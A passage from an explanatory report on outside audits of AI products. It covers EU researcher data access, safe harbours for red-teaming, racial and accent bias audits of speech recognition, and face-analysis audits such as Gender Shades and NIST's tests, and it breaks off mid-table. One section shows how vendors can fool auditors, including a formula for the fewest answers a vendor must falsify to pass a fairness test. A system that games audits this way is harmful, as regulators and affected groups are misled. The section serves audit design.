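4. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request with a deadline.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days.
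6. The platform provides access, for example inside a secure system from which researchers can't copy personal data.

The data can include what individual users saw, how the platform personalised its recommendations and the results of the company's own experiments. Researchers could not use this route until the Commission's detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. A researcher with a qualifying project could now request, for example, the ranking weights missing from X's published code.

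Article 40 has a simpler route for data that anyone can already see on the platform. Researchers at universities and nonprofits can apply directly to the company. The duty to provide this access took effect earlier, and platforms have often resisted it. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to public data too burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. One of its objections was that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data. X was also defending this kind of contract term in a California court.

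Auditors who have a right to data may still receive bad data. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, list cases in which companies delayed promised data, failed to provide it or supplied data with errors that undermined published research. Platforms' explanations of their own systems can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok in which some accounts had never commented on anything, yet the app gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 percent of the videos it showed them.

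A company that receives a formal request also learns who is asking and what they want to know. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2025 Reuters report about Japanese regulators who were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta found out which terms they used, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that appeared. The regulators then saw fewer scams, but Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

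The same trick works against a test of a model. Godinot and colleagues calculate the minimum number of answers, *m*, that a vendor must change to pass a test of whether two groups receive favourable decisions at similar rates:

*m* ≥ (*d* − *ε*) × *n*

Here *d* is the true gap between the groups, *ε* is the largest gap the auditor tolerates and *n* is the number of people in the smaller group. Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool on 200 applicants from each of two groups. The true gap is 12 percentage points and the auditor tolerates 2. The vendor could pass by changing as few as 20 of the 400 answers, because (0.12 − 0.02) × 200 = 20.

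If the auditor has already run 20 of these applicants through an ordinary account, and the vendor can't tell which ones, comparing the two sets of answers would catch the manipulation about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). But terms that ban multiple or false accounts could make this precaution a breach of contract. Godinot and colleagues propose a method in which the vendor must answer a much larger set of inputs, while encryption hides which ones the auditor will use. The vendor would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. The method needs the vendor's cooperation, so it is better suited to regulators with the power to compel that cooperation than to university teams.

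### Why Article 40 misses most AI vendors

The DSA regulates services that carry or store other people's content, such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It doesn't cover companies that sell speech recognition through an API or software for ranking job applicants, so researchers can't use Article 40 to request data from them, however many people their products affect. Researchers can, however, request data about a designated platform's recommendations or its use of a model to moderate posts.

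ChatGPT is a borderline case because it can search the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for a very large search engine. But Article 40 applies only to designated services. A duty covering ChatGPT's search would not necessarily extend to OpenAI's API or to other companies' chatbots.

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, but it gives researchers no right to demand access for their own projects. For most AI products, researchers still depend on what a vendor sells to everyone or agrees to share. A 2026 study of hiring decisions, for example, relied on a data-use agreement. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant deeper access through individual contracts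 whose terms the public rarely sees. Those developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

### The vendors' case

Companies have reasons to restrict access besides avoiding criticism. Records of real use can contain medical questions, job histories and private messages. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used even ordinary API access to work out properties of a model, extract parts of its training data, train a competing model on its answers and get around its safeguards. If a company promised never to suspend anyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers could avoid suspension by making the same claim.

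Brundage and colleagues favour much deeper outside scrutiny but accept that many details about safety and security are legitimately confidential. They propose that a few members of an audit team inspect the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Financial auditors and product-testing laboratories already handle secrets under controlled terms, so confidentiality alone is a weak reason to refuse all access.

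These objections are much stronger against requests for a model's internals or its users' conversations than against a typical audit of an error gap. An auditor who submits 500 of their own recordings to a speech recogniser receives 500 transcripts, which reveal nothing about other customers and too little about the model to copy it. Vendors could therefore permit this kind of testing at low risk, even if they have good reason to control deeper access.

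### Safe-harbour proposals

A safe harbour is a promise in law or contract not to sue or suspend researchers who test a system in good faith and follow set rules. Software companies have long made such promises to people who report security flaws. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed extending them to research on bias, misinformation and other harmful behaviour in AI systems. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.)

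Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a *legal* safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing what they find. Under a *technical* safe harbour, it would protect them from account suspensions. To separate researchers from attackers, they suggested that companies let universities or other trusted organisations vouch for researchers, and let suspended researchers appeal through a transparent process.

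Few of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed had promised anything so broad. Those with a safe harbour mostly restricted it to security research. OpenAI extended its own to "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though it remained unclear whether this covered, for example, an audit comparing error rates between accents. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, permitted stress tests of its API but made no explicit legal promise.

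Later proposals differ mainly in who would make the promise. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that companies can choose to adopt instead of writing their own. The Knight First Amendment Institute has proposed that Congress create a safe harbour for research that serves the public interest and protects privacy. This was still only a proposal in the institute's April 2026 brief with the ACLU. Brundage and colleagues want both governments and developers to adopt "targeted" safe harbours that apply only to auditors who follow established best practices. They add that these must not leave a liability gap, in which nobody is held responsible for harm that a careless auditor causes.

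A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, copyright owners or a deployer that uses its model, and the company can usually change its terms. A statute would last longer and cover every vendor, although strict conditions could exclude the journalists and independent testers who have carried out some of the best-known audits. Courts have already narrowed the CFAA, so researchers who audit AI products through an API would probably benefit more from protection from suspension than from another promise not to sue. That protection is also among the easiest of the proposed changes for a vendor to make, because it requires no new law and no access beyond what paying customers already have.

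## Testing speech recognition with transcribed recordings

Speech recognition suits outside audits because the right answer doesn't depend on the vendor. A person can listen to a recording and write down the words. The auditor then sends the recording to the vendor's API and compares the machine's transcript with the human one.

Developers test their own systems in the same way, but seldom with recordings that cover a range of accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the technical reports for 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in those reports took any account of accent diversity, while mainstream US English was always included.

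### Word error rate

The usual measure is the word error rate (WER). Software lines up the two transcripts and counts the words the machine got wrong (substitutions, *S*), left out (deletions, *D*) and added (insertions, *I*). It divides the total by the number of words in the human transcript, *N*:

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose a speaker says a 20-word sentence, and the machine gets 4 words wrong, leaves out 2 and adds 1. The WER is (4 + 2 + 1) / 20, or 35 percent. Because added words count as errors, a machine that adds many words can have a WER above 100 percent.

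WER counts every word equally, regardless of how much it affects the meaning. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) gives the example of a speaker who stumbles and says "on the on the rise". If a system transcribes this as "on the rise", it has deleted two of five words, for a WER of 40 percent, although nobody would misunderstand the result. Dropping the word "not" from a 20-word sentence gives a WER of only 5 percent but may reverse the meaning.

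The score also depends on how the auditor cleans up the transcripts before comparing them. Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions*, show this with a nine-word sentence in which the human wrote "analysed", "is not" and "forty two" and the machine wrote "analyzed", "isn't" and "42". The WER is 67 percent on the raw text, 56 percent after removing capitals and punctuation, and zero after also standardising spelling, contractions and numbers.

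Poor clean-up of the transcripts can create a gap in measured error rates between groups. Some human transcribers write "aks" when a Black speaker pronounces "ask" that way, but no speech recogniser uses that spelling. Unless the auditor changes it to "ask", a correctly recognised word is counted as an error, mostly in recordings of Black speakers.

### Five vendors and 115 speakers

The best-known audit of this kind, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews that linguists had already recorded and transcribed for other research. The interviews with Black speakers came from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a public collection. These speakers lived in Princeville, a small town in North Carolina; Washington, DC; or Rochester, New York. The interviews with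 white speakers came from a Californian collection, and these speakers lived in Sacramento or rural Humboldt County.

The researchers cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. Speech recognisers also perform differently by age and gender, so the researchers matched clips from Black speakers with comparable clips from white speakers. They used a statistical model to estimate the probability that a clip came from a Black speaker, based on the speaker's age and gender and the clip's length. They then paired clips from the two groups that had almost the same estimated probability, and dropped clips without a close match. This left 2,141 clips from 73 Black speakers and 2,141 from 42 white speakers, a total of 19.8 hours of audio.

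The average WER across the five vendors was 35 percent for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers, and every vendor had a higher rate for Black speakers. Microsoft had the lowest error rates, at 27 and 15 percent, and Apple had the highest, at 45 and 23 percent. Black men had the highest average WER, at 41 percent, compared with 30 percent for Black women, 21 percent for white men and 17 percent for white women.

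Average error rates understate how often the software produced unusable transcripts. If a transcript with a WER above 50 percent is unusable, the software failed on 23 percent of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6 percent of the clips of white speakers.

The median WER was 38 percent in Princeville and 31 percent in Washington but only 20 percent in Rochester, close to Sacramento's 18 percent and Humboldt's 15 percent. To find out why the rates differed, a linguist listened to 50 clips from each of the three places with Black speakers and counted features of African American Vernacular English, a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. The *dialect density* is this count divided by the number of words. For example, the 13-word sentence "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has five features, so its density is 5/13, or 0.38. The average density was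 0.19 in Princeville, 0.09 in Washington and 0.05 in Rochester, the same order as the error rates.

### Whether the words or the sounds caused the errors

Speech recognisers of that period generally had two main parts, an *acoustic model* that matched sounds to possible words and a *language model* that estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Either could have caused the gap, and a vendor would need to know which one to fix.

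Koenecke and colleagues first looked at vocabulary. They listed every word each system had produced anywhere in the test. These lists covered 98 to 99 percent of the words either group spoke, so missing words couldn't explain the gap.

The researchers could not inspect the vendors' language models, so they used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2, as substitutes. They measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of words a model treats as plausible at each point, so a lower figure means the text is easier to predict. Some African American grammar was harder for GPT-2 to predict. For example, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor". But across all the clips, GPT-2's perplexity was lower for Black speakers (45) than for white speakers (55), partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. If the vendors' language models behaved similarly,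 they should have made the Black speakers easier to transcribe.

Finally, the researchers searched the interviews for identical phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", spoken by both a Black person and a white person of the same gender and similar age. They found 206 matches. Because the words were identical, the remaining differences had to come from the sound.

| Vendor | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Gap in points |
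|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 16 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 11 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 10 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 6 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 6 |

On these phrases, the average error rate for Black speakers was still about double the rate for white speakers, though the average gap fell from 16 percentage points to about 10. Koenecke and colleagues describe the gap as equally large, which is true only of the ratio. They concluded that the acoustic models were the main problem, probably because the vendors had trained them on too few recordings of Black speakers.

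The phrase test is persuasive about the effect of the words, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pronunciation. The phrases in each pair came from two collections that different people recorded in different places. A poor microphone, like a difference in pronunciation, changes the sound that reaches the acoustic model.

### The Princeville tapes

A *confounder* is something that affects the result and also differs between the groups, so an auditor may mistake its effect for the effect of group membership. Li and colleagues argue that recording quality is a confounder in the collection of recordings of Black speakers, because interviewers in different towns used different equipment. They call this "confounding by provenance".

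Li and colleagues ran Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI had released publicly, on a larger version of the collection. The word error rate (WER) was 56 percent on short clips from Princeville, which the interviewers had recorded on tape, and 25 to 27 percent on clips from two places in Georgia, where the interviewers had used digital recorders. Li and colleagues then found a documentary film in which Black residents of Princeville gave similar interviews to a professional crew. On 316 utterances from the film, the WER was 29 percent.

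Better equipment may not explain all of the fall from 56 to 29 percent within one small town. People may speak more carefully for a film crew, and film editors tend to keep the clearest passages. Whisper's training data may also have included the film, since it is on YouTube and OpenAI trained Whisper on audio from the internet.

Princeville has both poor tapes and the most distinctive speech, so its high error rate can't be attributed to either alone. When Li and colleagues trained small language models on the transcripts from each place and tested them on the others, nearly all the models did worst on Princeville. Li and colleagues accept that Whisper handles African American English worse than other kinds of speech, but they tested no white speakers, so they could not estimate how much of the racial gap the recordings explain.

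The 2020 results suggest that recording format alone does not explain the higher error rates for Black speakers. Koenecke and colleagues disclosed that the Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette and those from the other four places digitally, though they thought this unlikely to affect their main results. Only 21 of their 73 Black speakers came from Princeville. Another 39 came from Washington, where the median WER was still 13 to 16 points higher than at the two Californian sites. Washington and Rochester are a better comparison, because interviewers recorded both digitally in 2016 for the same collection. Washington had nearly twice Rochester's dialect density and a median WER 11 points higher.

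The tapes therefore probably inflated the 35 percent average, but they can't have produced the whole gap. Some other difference between the two collections might have contributed. The human transcribers marked something as unintelligible in 16 percent of the clips of Black speakers and 11 percent of the Californian ones, which could mean that the Californian recordings were slightly clearer. But the results hardly changed when Koenecke and colleagues removed all the clips with doubtful content.

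Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the errors by training Whisper further on part of the collection. Its average WER on the rest fell from 34 to 27 percent, but on the Princeville film it rose from 29 to 82 percent. A vendor that trained its model on an auditor's public recordings after an audit might likewise score well on a repeat of the test while serving other Black speakers no better, or even worse.

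### Speakers from a single region

Auditors can also deal with confounding by choosing speakers from one place and recording them all in the same way. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, did this with long-term residents of the Pacific Northwest of the United States. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM on 16 people: four Black, four white, four Chicano and four Yakama (a Native American people of Washington State), with two men and two women in each group. Everyone read words aloud in the sentence "write ___ today".

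The average WER was 20 percent for Black speakers, 15 percent for white speakers, 23 percent for Chicano speakers and 21 percent for Yakama speakers. The gap between Black and white speakers was 10 points for Apple and Google and 2 points for Amazon. IBM's WER was 21 percent for both groups, although Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems.

This study avoids the two main weaknesses of the 2020 audit, since neither region nor equipment can explain its result. But four people are too few to represent a group. If one of the four Black speakers had a WER 20 points higher than the other three, that person alone would raise the group's average by 5 points, which is the whole gap. Reading single words in a fixed frame is also unlike conversation, where Scott and colleagues expect dialect features to be more common.

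The researchers attribute much of the problem to particular vowels, for example when a system writes "cot" for "caught". This explanation is plausible, but they have little direct evidence for it. In Apple's transcripts of the Black speakers, only 13 of 1,854 errors coincided with the three features they tracked most closely.

The drop from a 16-point gap in 2020 to a 5-point gap here isn't evidence of progress, because the Pacific Northwest study is not a re-audit. It used different speakers, a different kind of speech and only four of the five vendors. The researchers tested the systems in 2022, earlier than the study's date suggests.

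*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) used a larger set of more natural recordings, of conversations between home healthcare nurses and their Black and white patients, to test two Amazon services and two publicly available models. All four systems did significantly worse for Black patients, according to a summary in *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on AI note-taking for nurses. Because both groups were receiving the same kind of care, differences in recording conditions are a less likely explanation than they were in 2020, though background noise can still vary between patients' homes.

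### When software scores the speaker

Errors in a transcript can affect later decisions about the speaker. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates tutors by analysing transcripts of their lessons. When people transcribed the lessons, Black tutors scored better on the study's measures of classroom talk. When a speech recogniser transcribed the same lessons, this advantage no longer appeared.

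Newer AI models can judge a recording without a separate transcript. WER can't measure bias in those judgements, because a score for an interview has no agreed right answer. Auditors can instead use a paired-input test, giving the model the same words in different accents. University of Washington researchers did this with Google and OpenAI models that were scoring interviews and tests. The models gave higher scores to American and British speakers than to Chinese and Nigerian speakers reading the same script, as Schlosser reported in *Accent bias* (2026) for the news site GeekWire.

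A script keeps the words constant, but the readers still differ in pace, fluency and microphone. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reduced these differences by using voice cloning to produce the same requests in six accents. It then used another AI model to rate three audio models' answers. LFM2-Audio's average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for the highest-scoring accent (southern British) than for the lowest-scoring one (eastern European). For Qwen3-Omni, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring accents was only 0.14 points.

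The results also depended on how the answers were judged. When the rating model picked the best and worst answers from a group instead of scoring each one, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream US English. The models did not become rude to anyone, and 88 percent of the comparisons of respectfulness were ties. Where bias appeared, it was in how useful the advice was, which a single user would have no way of noticing.

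Cloned voices may contain their own oddities, so tests with real speakers are still useful. *VIBE* (2026) measured accent bias in audio models with real recordings, then repeated the test on a second, unrelated collection with different accents and sentences. The models ranked similarly on both collections, with a correlation of 0.76. Both collections showed the most bias when the models gave advice and the least when they reviewed job candidates. On the second collection, the average bias scores for these two uses were 8.25 and 1.97. An auditor who tested only one of them would get a poor estimate of bias in the other.

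The auditor also has to decide what the score is for. In a job interview, two people who give the same answer in the same words should presumably get the same mark. But in a pronunciation test, some difference between speakers may be legitimate, and the auditor would need ratings from trained human examiners to tell whether the model's scores differ too much.

### What a speech audit should hold constant

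Comparing groups only within the same collection of recordings is the surest protection against confounding. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) does this because differences between collections may affect accuracy more than differences between groups of speakers. If two collections each contain both groups, they can serve as separate tests of the same finding.

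Few collections of transcribed recordings are suitable. Metzger and colleagues, who found no reliable narrowing of accent gaps between 2021 and 2025, considered 39 and used four. Some of the others lacked accent labels, some had no native speakers for comparison and some were too noisy. An auditor who has to combine collections could at least degrade the clearer recordings until they resemble the poorer ones, then measure how much of the accent gap remains.

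Having everyone read the same text removes differences in vocabulary and grammar. In the Speech Accent Archive, one collection that Metzger and colleagues used, thousands of people read the same short paragraph about a shopping trip. However, scripts can make a system look better than it is. Some of the newest systems in that study had a gap between accents of about 10 points on simple scripted sentences and about 20 points on unscripted speech. A good audit would therefore use scripted speech to help identify the cause of a gap and unscripted speech to show its size.

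Auditors also need to take care with the vendor's settings. Kuhn and colleagues tested eleven services on recordings of university lectures and found that live transcription, which produces text while the person is still speaking, was significantly less accurate than processing a finished recording. In the 2020 audit, Apple's system transcribed live, while the other four appeared to wait for the whole clip, so Apple's last place is not a fair comparison. The gap between Black and white speakers in Apple's results is more reliable, because the system transcribed both groups the same way.

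Auditors should also plan their sample around the number of speakers rather than the number of clips. The 2,141 clips of Black speakers in the 2020 audit came from 73 people, about 29 clips each, and transcripts of one person's clips tend to contain the same errors. Another thousand clips from the same people would add much less information than clips from another 50 speakers.

Holding everything constant, however, could hide the problem the audit was meant to find. An auditor who matched speakers on dialect density, for instance, would compare white speakers only with the Black speakers who sound most like them, and might report no gap. Whether to match recording quality depends on what the auditor wants to measure. To show that a model handles a dialect badly, the auditor needs equally good recordings of both groups. But if a company uses the model to transcribe phone calls, customers who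 mostly call on cheap phones from noisy places get worse transcripts whatever their dialect. The auditor would need recordings of real calls to measure that harm, and clean recordings of the same speakers to find out how much of it comes from the model's handling of their speech.

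## Testing face analysis with a balanced set of images

Face-analysis software takes a photograph and estimates something about the person in it, such as their age or sex. Auditors can test it through an API, as they do speech recognition. In 2017 the obstacle was finding suitable photographs. The standard collections of faces contained so few darker-skinned women that a product could often misclassify them and still score well overall.

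### How older image sets hid the errors

Developers often reported their systems' accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs that was an estimated 77.5 percent male and 83.5 percent white. One face-recognition system had reached 97.35 percent accuracy on it, but its developers gave no separate figures by race or sex.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) checked two existing collections of face images for skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 86.2 percent of Adience, a collection for testing gender and age software, and 79.6 percent of IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse. Only 22 of the 500 people in IJB-A, or 4.4 percent, were darker-skinned women. A product that mislabelled a third of those women and nobody else would still be about 98.5 percent accurate on the whole collection.

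The way researchers gathered faces may have added to the imbalance. Many ran face-detection software over pictures from the internet and kept the faces it found. If the software tended to miss faces with darker skin, the missed faces never entered the collection, and later tests using that collection couldn't reveal the problem.

### Portraits from six parliaments

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of members of parliament. The members were public figures, and government websites offered their photographs under permissive licences. Buolamwini and Gebru used a ranking of parliaments by share of women to choose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Finland, Iceland and Sweden). The test set included 1,270 people.

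The researchers sorted the portraits by skin type instead of race, because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour can vary widely within one category. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, developed by dermatologists, which has six types from lightest to darkest. Three people, including both authors, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. The researchers then grouped types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker", partly because someone judging skin type from a photograph can easily be wrong by one type.

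The researchers labeled each person's gender using names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance. They used only two categories because the products did, and the vendors' documentation didn't explain whether the products were meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. The audit therefore can't show how the products treated transgender people.

The finished set had 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Gebru at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft was one of the companies they audited. Birhane and colleagues don't count auditors as external if they have a contract with the audited company, so by their test this audit, the best-known external audit of an AI product, was only partly external.

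### Error rates for the four groups

In April and May 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru sent the portraits to gender-classification products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, whose product is called Face++. The error rate for a group *S* is:

err(*S*) = faces in *S* with the wrong label / faces in *S* with any label

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
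| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Random guessing between the two possible labels would be wrong half the time, so IBM and Face++ did only moderately better than chance on darker-skinned women. These women made up 21 percent of the test set but received 61 to 72 percent of the wrong labels, depending on the product.

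Reporting results by gender alone, or by skin type alone, would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate for all women was 10.7 percent, but the rates for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women were very different. Skin type alone does not explain the errors either, since Face++ did slightly better on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be associated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the vendors' training data.

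Readers can check the paper's arithmetic because it gives the size of each group. It describes the error rate as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would normally mean the share of "female" labels that were wrong. But Microsoft's four rates, weighted by group size, average to its overall rate of 6.3 percent, which works only if the figures show the share of women who got the wrong label, as in the formula above. The same check suggests a mistake in one figure for Face++. Its published error rate of 4.7 percent for all lighter-skinned people implies a rate of nearly 10 percent for lighter-skinned women, not the reported 6.0 percent. The main finding about darker-skinned women doesn't depend on this figure.

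### Whether the photographs caused the gap

Image resolution and pose were possible confounders in the parliamentary portraits. Nearly all the lighter-skinned people came from Europe, where the portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses. Only 19 of the 609 European members had darker skin.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the 437 South African portraits, which had the most consistent poses and lighting and included 91 lighter-skinned people. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 23.8 percent for Microsoft, 36.0 percent for Face++ and 33.1 percent for IBM, close to the rates for the full set. Microsoft's system made no errors on any other group.

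This is good evidence that differences between the countries' photographs did not produce the gap. But the comparison groups were small, with only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and a camera set up to expose lighter skin well could lose detail in darker faces even within the same parliament. A repeat of the audit in August 2018 found large improvements on the same portraits, so vendors could evidently overcome any such difficulty.

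All the portraits were posed and reasonably well lit, so error rates would probably have been higher on ordinary snapshots.

### Uncertain answers and undetected faces

IBM tested an updated version of its product on its own replica of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women. Outside testers repeated the original audit in August 2018 and got 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 percent, while the outside testers counted every answer.

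Suppose a product labels photos of 100 women. Sixty of the labels have a confidence above 99 percent, and 2 of those are wrong. Of the other 40 labels, 15 are wrong. The vendor can correctly report an error rate of 3.3 percent by counting only the high-confidence labels (2 out of 60), and an auditor can correctly report 17 percent by counting all of them (17 out of 100). The vendor's figure is relevant to a deployer who has an employee check the 40 less certain labels. An app that uses every label will have the auditor's error rate.

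A vendor that reports results only for confident answers should also report how many people in each group got no confident answer. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A 99 percent cut-off would have excluded more of those women than of any other group. But the cut-off may not explain the whole difference between 3.46 and 16.97 percent, because IBM used its own set of images.

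*Note to Press* (2019), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, accepts that some products had been less accurate on darker and female faces but calls the repeat audit misleading because it ignored confidence levels. This criticism doesn't apply to the original results for Microsoft and Face++, because in 2017 their APIs returned only a label, without confidence scores that customers could use to filter the answers.

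The formula also leaves out faces that the software fails to detect. If a product detects 80 of 100 women and mislabels 8 of those 80, its error rate is 10 percent, although it has failed on 28 of the 100. Auditors can avoid this problem by also reporting how many faces in each group the software failed to detect.

### Amazon, the ACLU and the match threshold

The ACLU and Amazon also disagreed about which answers to count, but their dispute concerned face recognition, which compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the threshold is the lowest score that counts as a match.

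*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) reports that the ACLU used Amazon's product, Rekognition, to build a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and search it for every member of Congress. The test cost $12.33. Rekognition falsely matched 28 of the 535 members with someone who had been arrested.

About 11 of those 28 were people of colour, who made up 20 percent of Congress. The false-match rate was therefore roughly 10 percent for members of colour and 4 percent for the others. If race made no difference, a result this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.5 percent of the time. But the racial make-up of the arrest photos could also have affected the rates.

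Amazon defended its default confidence threshold of 80 percent as suitable for many general uses, according to extracts in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). It objected that police should use 99 percent, which is technically sound because a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches. Amazon later reported that it had compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces and found no false matches at 99 percent, but it didn't report how many true matches that setting would miss.

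The ACLU based its case on what customers would do. Rekognition set the same default threshold for everyone without asking about the purpose, and the ACLU pointed out that Amazon's own website showed an 80 percent threshold for verifying identities by face. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* adds that Amazon first recommended 95 percent for police, then raised it to 99 percent the next day. In 2017, Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had written a guide to searching arrest photos that used an 85 percent threshold.

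That sheriff's office later said, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. According to *About Face*, by the US government-watchdog group POGO, the office's system returned the five closest matches, however low their scores. The ACLU tested at a threshold of 80 percent and Amazon at 99 percent, so neither test reproduced this use. To audit it, researchers would have to measure how often officers shown five faces pick the wrong person.

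### Labelling a face and matching two faces

Amazon objected to the 2018 repeat of Gender Shades, which also tested Rekognition's gender labels and found an error rate of 31.4 percent for darker-skinned women. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, an Amazon manager, argued that gender labelling and face recognition are separate features with different technology and training data, so errors in one can't be used to measure the accuracy of the other. He also said that the researchers tested an outdated version and that Amazon's own test of 12,000 images found no significant difference in accuracy between six ethnic groups. But he gave no error rates, and Amazon grouped people by ethnicity instead of skin type, so outsiders couldn't compare the two tests.

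Wood was right that gender classification and face recognition are different tasks. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) explain how they differ in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. A gender classifier assigns one photograph a label from a set its developers fixed in advance. A face recogniser turns each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, usually for people who weren't in its training data. It can make a *false positive*, which matches photographs of two different people, or a *false negative*, which fails to match two photographs of the same person.

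Grother and colleagues at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, noted that people had widely cited gender-classification studies as evidence against face recognition, though the studies had not tested it. To test recognition directly, they ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from visa and immigration applications, border crossings and arrests.

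False-positive rates differed far more between groups than false-negative rates, which usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With high-quality application photographs, false-positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for eastern Europeans, and the highest and lowest rates often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. Several algorithms from China, however, had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men, though this difference was smaller than the one by race.

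According to NIST's summary, Black women had higher rates of false positives when the algorithms searched a database of 1.6 million arrest photos. But some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference between groups in these searches, so large differences aren't inevitable.

The NIST results support the concern behind Gender Shades, but they don't justify inferring how well a system recognises faces from how well it classifies gender. A vendor could fix every error in its gender classification and still sell a face recognition system that mistakes one Black woman for another.

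Grother and colleagues also criticise a common method in academic tests of face recognition. Researchers often choose a separate threshold for each group so that every group has the same false-positive rate, then compare false negatives. Most real systems use one threshold for everyone, so this method hides the differences between groups in false positives, which are larger than the differences in false negatives. An auditor should instead use a single threshold and report both error rates for each group.

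NIST's test is much larger than any test a university team could run through an API, but developers choose which algorithms to submit, and these may be prototypes. Wood wrote in 2019 that Rekognition, a cloud service, couldn't be downloaded for testing elsewhere. NIST has continued its testing, and its September 2026 results still show differences between demographic groups (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

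### Searches of the British police database

Police in the United Kingdom run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds some 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the results of a detailed test of Cognitec's software, which runs these searches. The test is less independent than a university audit because the Home Office, the ministry that provides the database, commissioned it, but it examined the version that police were using.

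The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, including actors and police cadets, in settings from a custody-style studio to outdoor selfies. It searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, with roughly 30,000 in each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men). This balance removed the uncertainty about the database that had affected the ACLU's test.

With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match above the threshold would be false.

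| Group | False matches, threshold 0.8 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
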